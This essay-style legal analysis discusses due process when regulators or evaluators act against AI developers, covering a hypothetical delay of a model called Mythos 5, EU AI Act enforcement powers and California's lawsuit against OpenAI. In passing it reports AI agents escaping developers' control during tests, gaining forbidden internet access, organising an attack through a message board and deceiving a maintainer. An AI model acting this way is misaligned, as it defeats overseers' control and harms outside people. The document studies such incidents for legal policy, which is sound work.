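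Suppose that Mythos 5 had still been awaiting release when AISI discovered its attack on the volunteer maintainer on 28 July 2026, and that an American agency had the power to delay the release. Anthropic's interest would have been the revenue from the model and its position against competitors. A large company can survive a delay more easily than a family can survive without an income. But Eldridge could recover missed payments, whereas Anthropic could not recover three months of lost sales, and a model may be replaced by its successor within a few months. This favours a short delay and a quick review.

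The transcript left little doubt about what Mythos 5 had done. The agency's main risk would have been blaming the model for faults in AISI's test. The easiest safeguard would have been to give Anthropic the transcript and a few days to reply. Its reply could have exposed factual mistakes, but it might also have misled the agency, since Anthropic later had to withdraw its first explanation of its own incidents.

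Rerunning the test would have been more useful than a courtroom hearing. Evaluators could have corrected the faulty prompts, isolated the agents and replaced the internet with a simulation, then checked whether Mythos 5 still attacked outsiders. Cross-examination would probably have added little, since the main dispute would have been about what the model does rather than whether a witness was honest.

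Even a costly rerun can be worthwhile. Suppose each week of delay costs the developer $20 million and the agency thinks there is a 30% chance that the delay is needless. If a rerun could reveal a needless delay after four weeks instead of twelve, it would save an average of 0.3 × 8 × $20 million, or $48 million. These figures are invented, and a real agency would also have to allow for misleading results.

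The public interest includes protecting strangers such as the maintainer, but also giving users access to a useful model and not wasting evaluators' time. The case for acting before a hearing is strongest if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because it could not undo that. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, the agency could instead allow a limited release with fewer tools and withdraw it after another incident.

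The three factors therefore support an immediate but temporary delay, with written reasons, a quick reply from the developer and a rerun of the test. The delay should end on a fixed date unless the new evidence justifies extending it. A single incident is much weaker grounds for an indefinite ban, especially when the developer can't examine the evidence or repeat the test.

### The European Union's powers

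The European Commission already has powers of this kind. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents from a provider (the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the market). The office can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

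The Commission can appoint outside experts for an evaluation and request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. It must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the request and set a deadline. METR had no such powers in the Hugging Face inquiry.

If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the Union, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal or recall. The Act uses "serious and substantiated" as a standard of evidence but does not define it or set a minimum number of incidents or test runs.

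Before imposing such a measure, the Commission must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. This resembles the temporary delay that the *Mathews* factors support. The right to be heard comes from the Union's general rules on product safety, which the AI Act extends to these providers.

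Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply, much as the SEC does with a Wells notice. The Commission must also show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, but does not have to prove anything about the model's intent. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

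A provider can therefore lose access to the market after fewer procedural steps than a fine would require, which makes sense if the restriction is urgent and easy to lift. But because the duties apply mainly to models on the market, the Commission may be unable to intervene when an unreleased research model attacks somebody during a test.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in may be the first major test of these ideas in an American court. The state opened a formal investigation in August 2026 and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, it sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company's for-profit arm, in San Francisco.

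The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it to the company. In its August account, OpenAI instead attributes the discovery to an internal alert.

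The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

California relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and on its law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant. It could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every person who saw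 a misleading statement. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order controlling how it runs tests might matter more than a penalty of either size.

The dispute will depend heavily on foreseeability. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Proving foreseeability would help the state show that OpenAI knew of the danger and that its assurances about strict control were misleading. In ordinary negligence law, a defendant need only foresee the general kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. By that standard, it would not matter that nobody expected agents to organise an attack through a message board.

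There is some evidence for the claim, since one OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, more than a month before the attack. The figure of 80 is less useful without dates, because incidents after July aren't evidence of what OpenAI should have foreseen before then. Almost any disaster can look predictable afterwards, so the court should give most weight to warnings and safety assessments that OpenAI's staff wrote before the attack.

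In a statement quoted by Smalley, OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It said the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". This may be a good argument about fair treatment, but it does not help OpenAI on foreseeability, because a problem that every laboratory has identified is a recognised hazard.

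A company can be liable even when it follows its industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about two tugs whose barges sank in a storm, Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable for not providing working radios that could have received weather warnings. Most tug companies did not provide them either, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

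OpenAI could still argue that no rule specified how to isolate agents during a test. The Wyndham decision suggests that a company can have fair notice of a broad duty without a list of technical measures, though it interpreted a federal statute and does not bind California's courts. In 2025 the state said it had secured concessions from OpenAI that would ensure the company prioritised safety (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). OpenAI therefore knew that the state cared about safety, but such a general promise gives little guidance on which precautions a cyber test needs. Lack of fair warning is a weaker defence to the deception claim, because OpenAI chose how to describe its safeguards.

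Four days before California sued, four non-profit groups filed a separate case under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as defendants alongside OpenAI. Unlike the attorney general, private groups must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, which may be difficult if the agents attacked someone else.

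The state's claims remain allegations. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reported on 23 November that Attorney General Rob Bonta had discussed the case in a newsletter. Press coverage up to that date mentions no ruling.

### A model is not a defendant

In all these cases, the party with legal rights is a company or a person. A model owns nothing, can't pay a fine and has no legal right to a hearing. An assessor's finding that Mythos 5 deceived a maintainer can cost Anthropic sales or expose it to a lawsuit, so Anthropic is the one that needs a chance to respond.

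For this reason, a model's misconduct and its developer's guilt need separate findings. The government could act on the danger posed by the orca Tilikum without deciding whether he meant to kill. A regulator can likewise restrict an agent because it is dangerous, even if its developer did nothing wrong.

Intent is hard to establish for both a model and a company. A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why it acted, and different employees may each know only part of what a company knows, as happened at OpenAI with the message board. In a 1987 case about a bank that had failed to report large cash transactions, a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. This stops a company from escaping responsibility by keeping its departments apart, but it can also attribute to the company a full understanding that no single person had. Negligence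 avoids some of this difficulty because the regulator can ask what precautions a careful company would have taken.

The comparison also fails because investigators can run a model again. American courts generally do not let prosecutors use a defendant's past misconduct to argue that they probably did the same thing again. A jury could give a few old events too much weight, and nobody can repeat the situation to see how often the defendant would act the same way. Investigators can do something close to this with a model. If it attacks in 40% of 1,000 independent replays, the margin of error is about three percentage points. A model's past conduct can therefore be much more informative than a person's, provided that the replays resemble the situations the investigators care about.

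Those replays are best for predicting what a model will do. To prove what happened in the original run, investigators still need the transcript.

A developer can also retrain a model before anyone reaches a judgment. This is usually desirable, since a dangerous model shouldn't stay unchanged for the sake of a trial. American courts encourage repairs by generally refusing to treat them as proof of earlier negligence, and a similar rule would suit retraining. But the developer should have to keep a secure copy of the original model, as a company in a lawsuit has to keep relevant documents. Investigators could use the old version to establish responsibility for the incident and the new one to decide whether to allow a release. A finding against the old version should not automatically block its replacement.

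### How much process a voluntary evaluator owes

Due process restrains governments because they can fine, confine or ban. METR can't do any of these things to a developer. If it had to send formal charges, hold a hearing and meet a court's standard of proof before publishing, it would publish fewer reports and warn people later. A large company would gain little from these protections, since it can already publish a reply the same day and sue for defamation over a false statement of fact. The company also usually has more lawyers, and often better evidence, than the evaluator.

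But a published finding can seriously harm a developer even if the evaluator imposes no penalty. Customers may cancel contracts, investors may withdraw and a regulator may open a case. The harm can be worse for a small developer, which might lose its only large customer before it can correct a mistake.

American constitutional law gives this objection only partial support. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police circulated a leaflet naming a man as an active shoplifter although no court had convicted him. The Supreme Court held that damage to reputation alone did not entitle him to due process. In the Fox case, Kennedy treated reputational harm as a further reason to set the rulings aside, but only in combination with the FCC's power to consider them when setting later penalties. The decisions suggest that an official evaluator, such as a government institute, should offer stronger safeguards when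 its reports can lead to legal restrictions.

A private evaluator can still adopt the inexpensive parts of due process. Before publishing, it can tell the developer which rule it is applying and what evidence it has, then allow a short, fixed period for a reply. If a small developer can't afford the tests it would need to reply, the evaluator should give it more help. If the evaluator later discovers a mistake, it should correct the report as prominently as it announced the original finding, because the developer may have no court of appeal.
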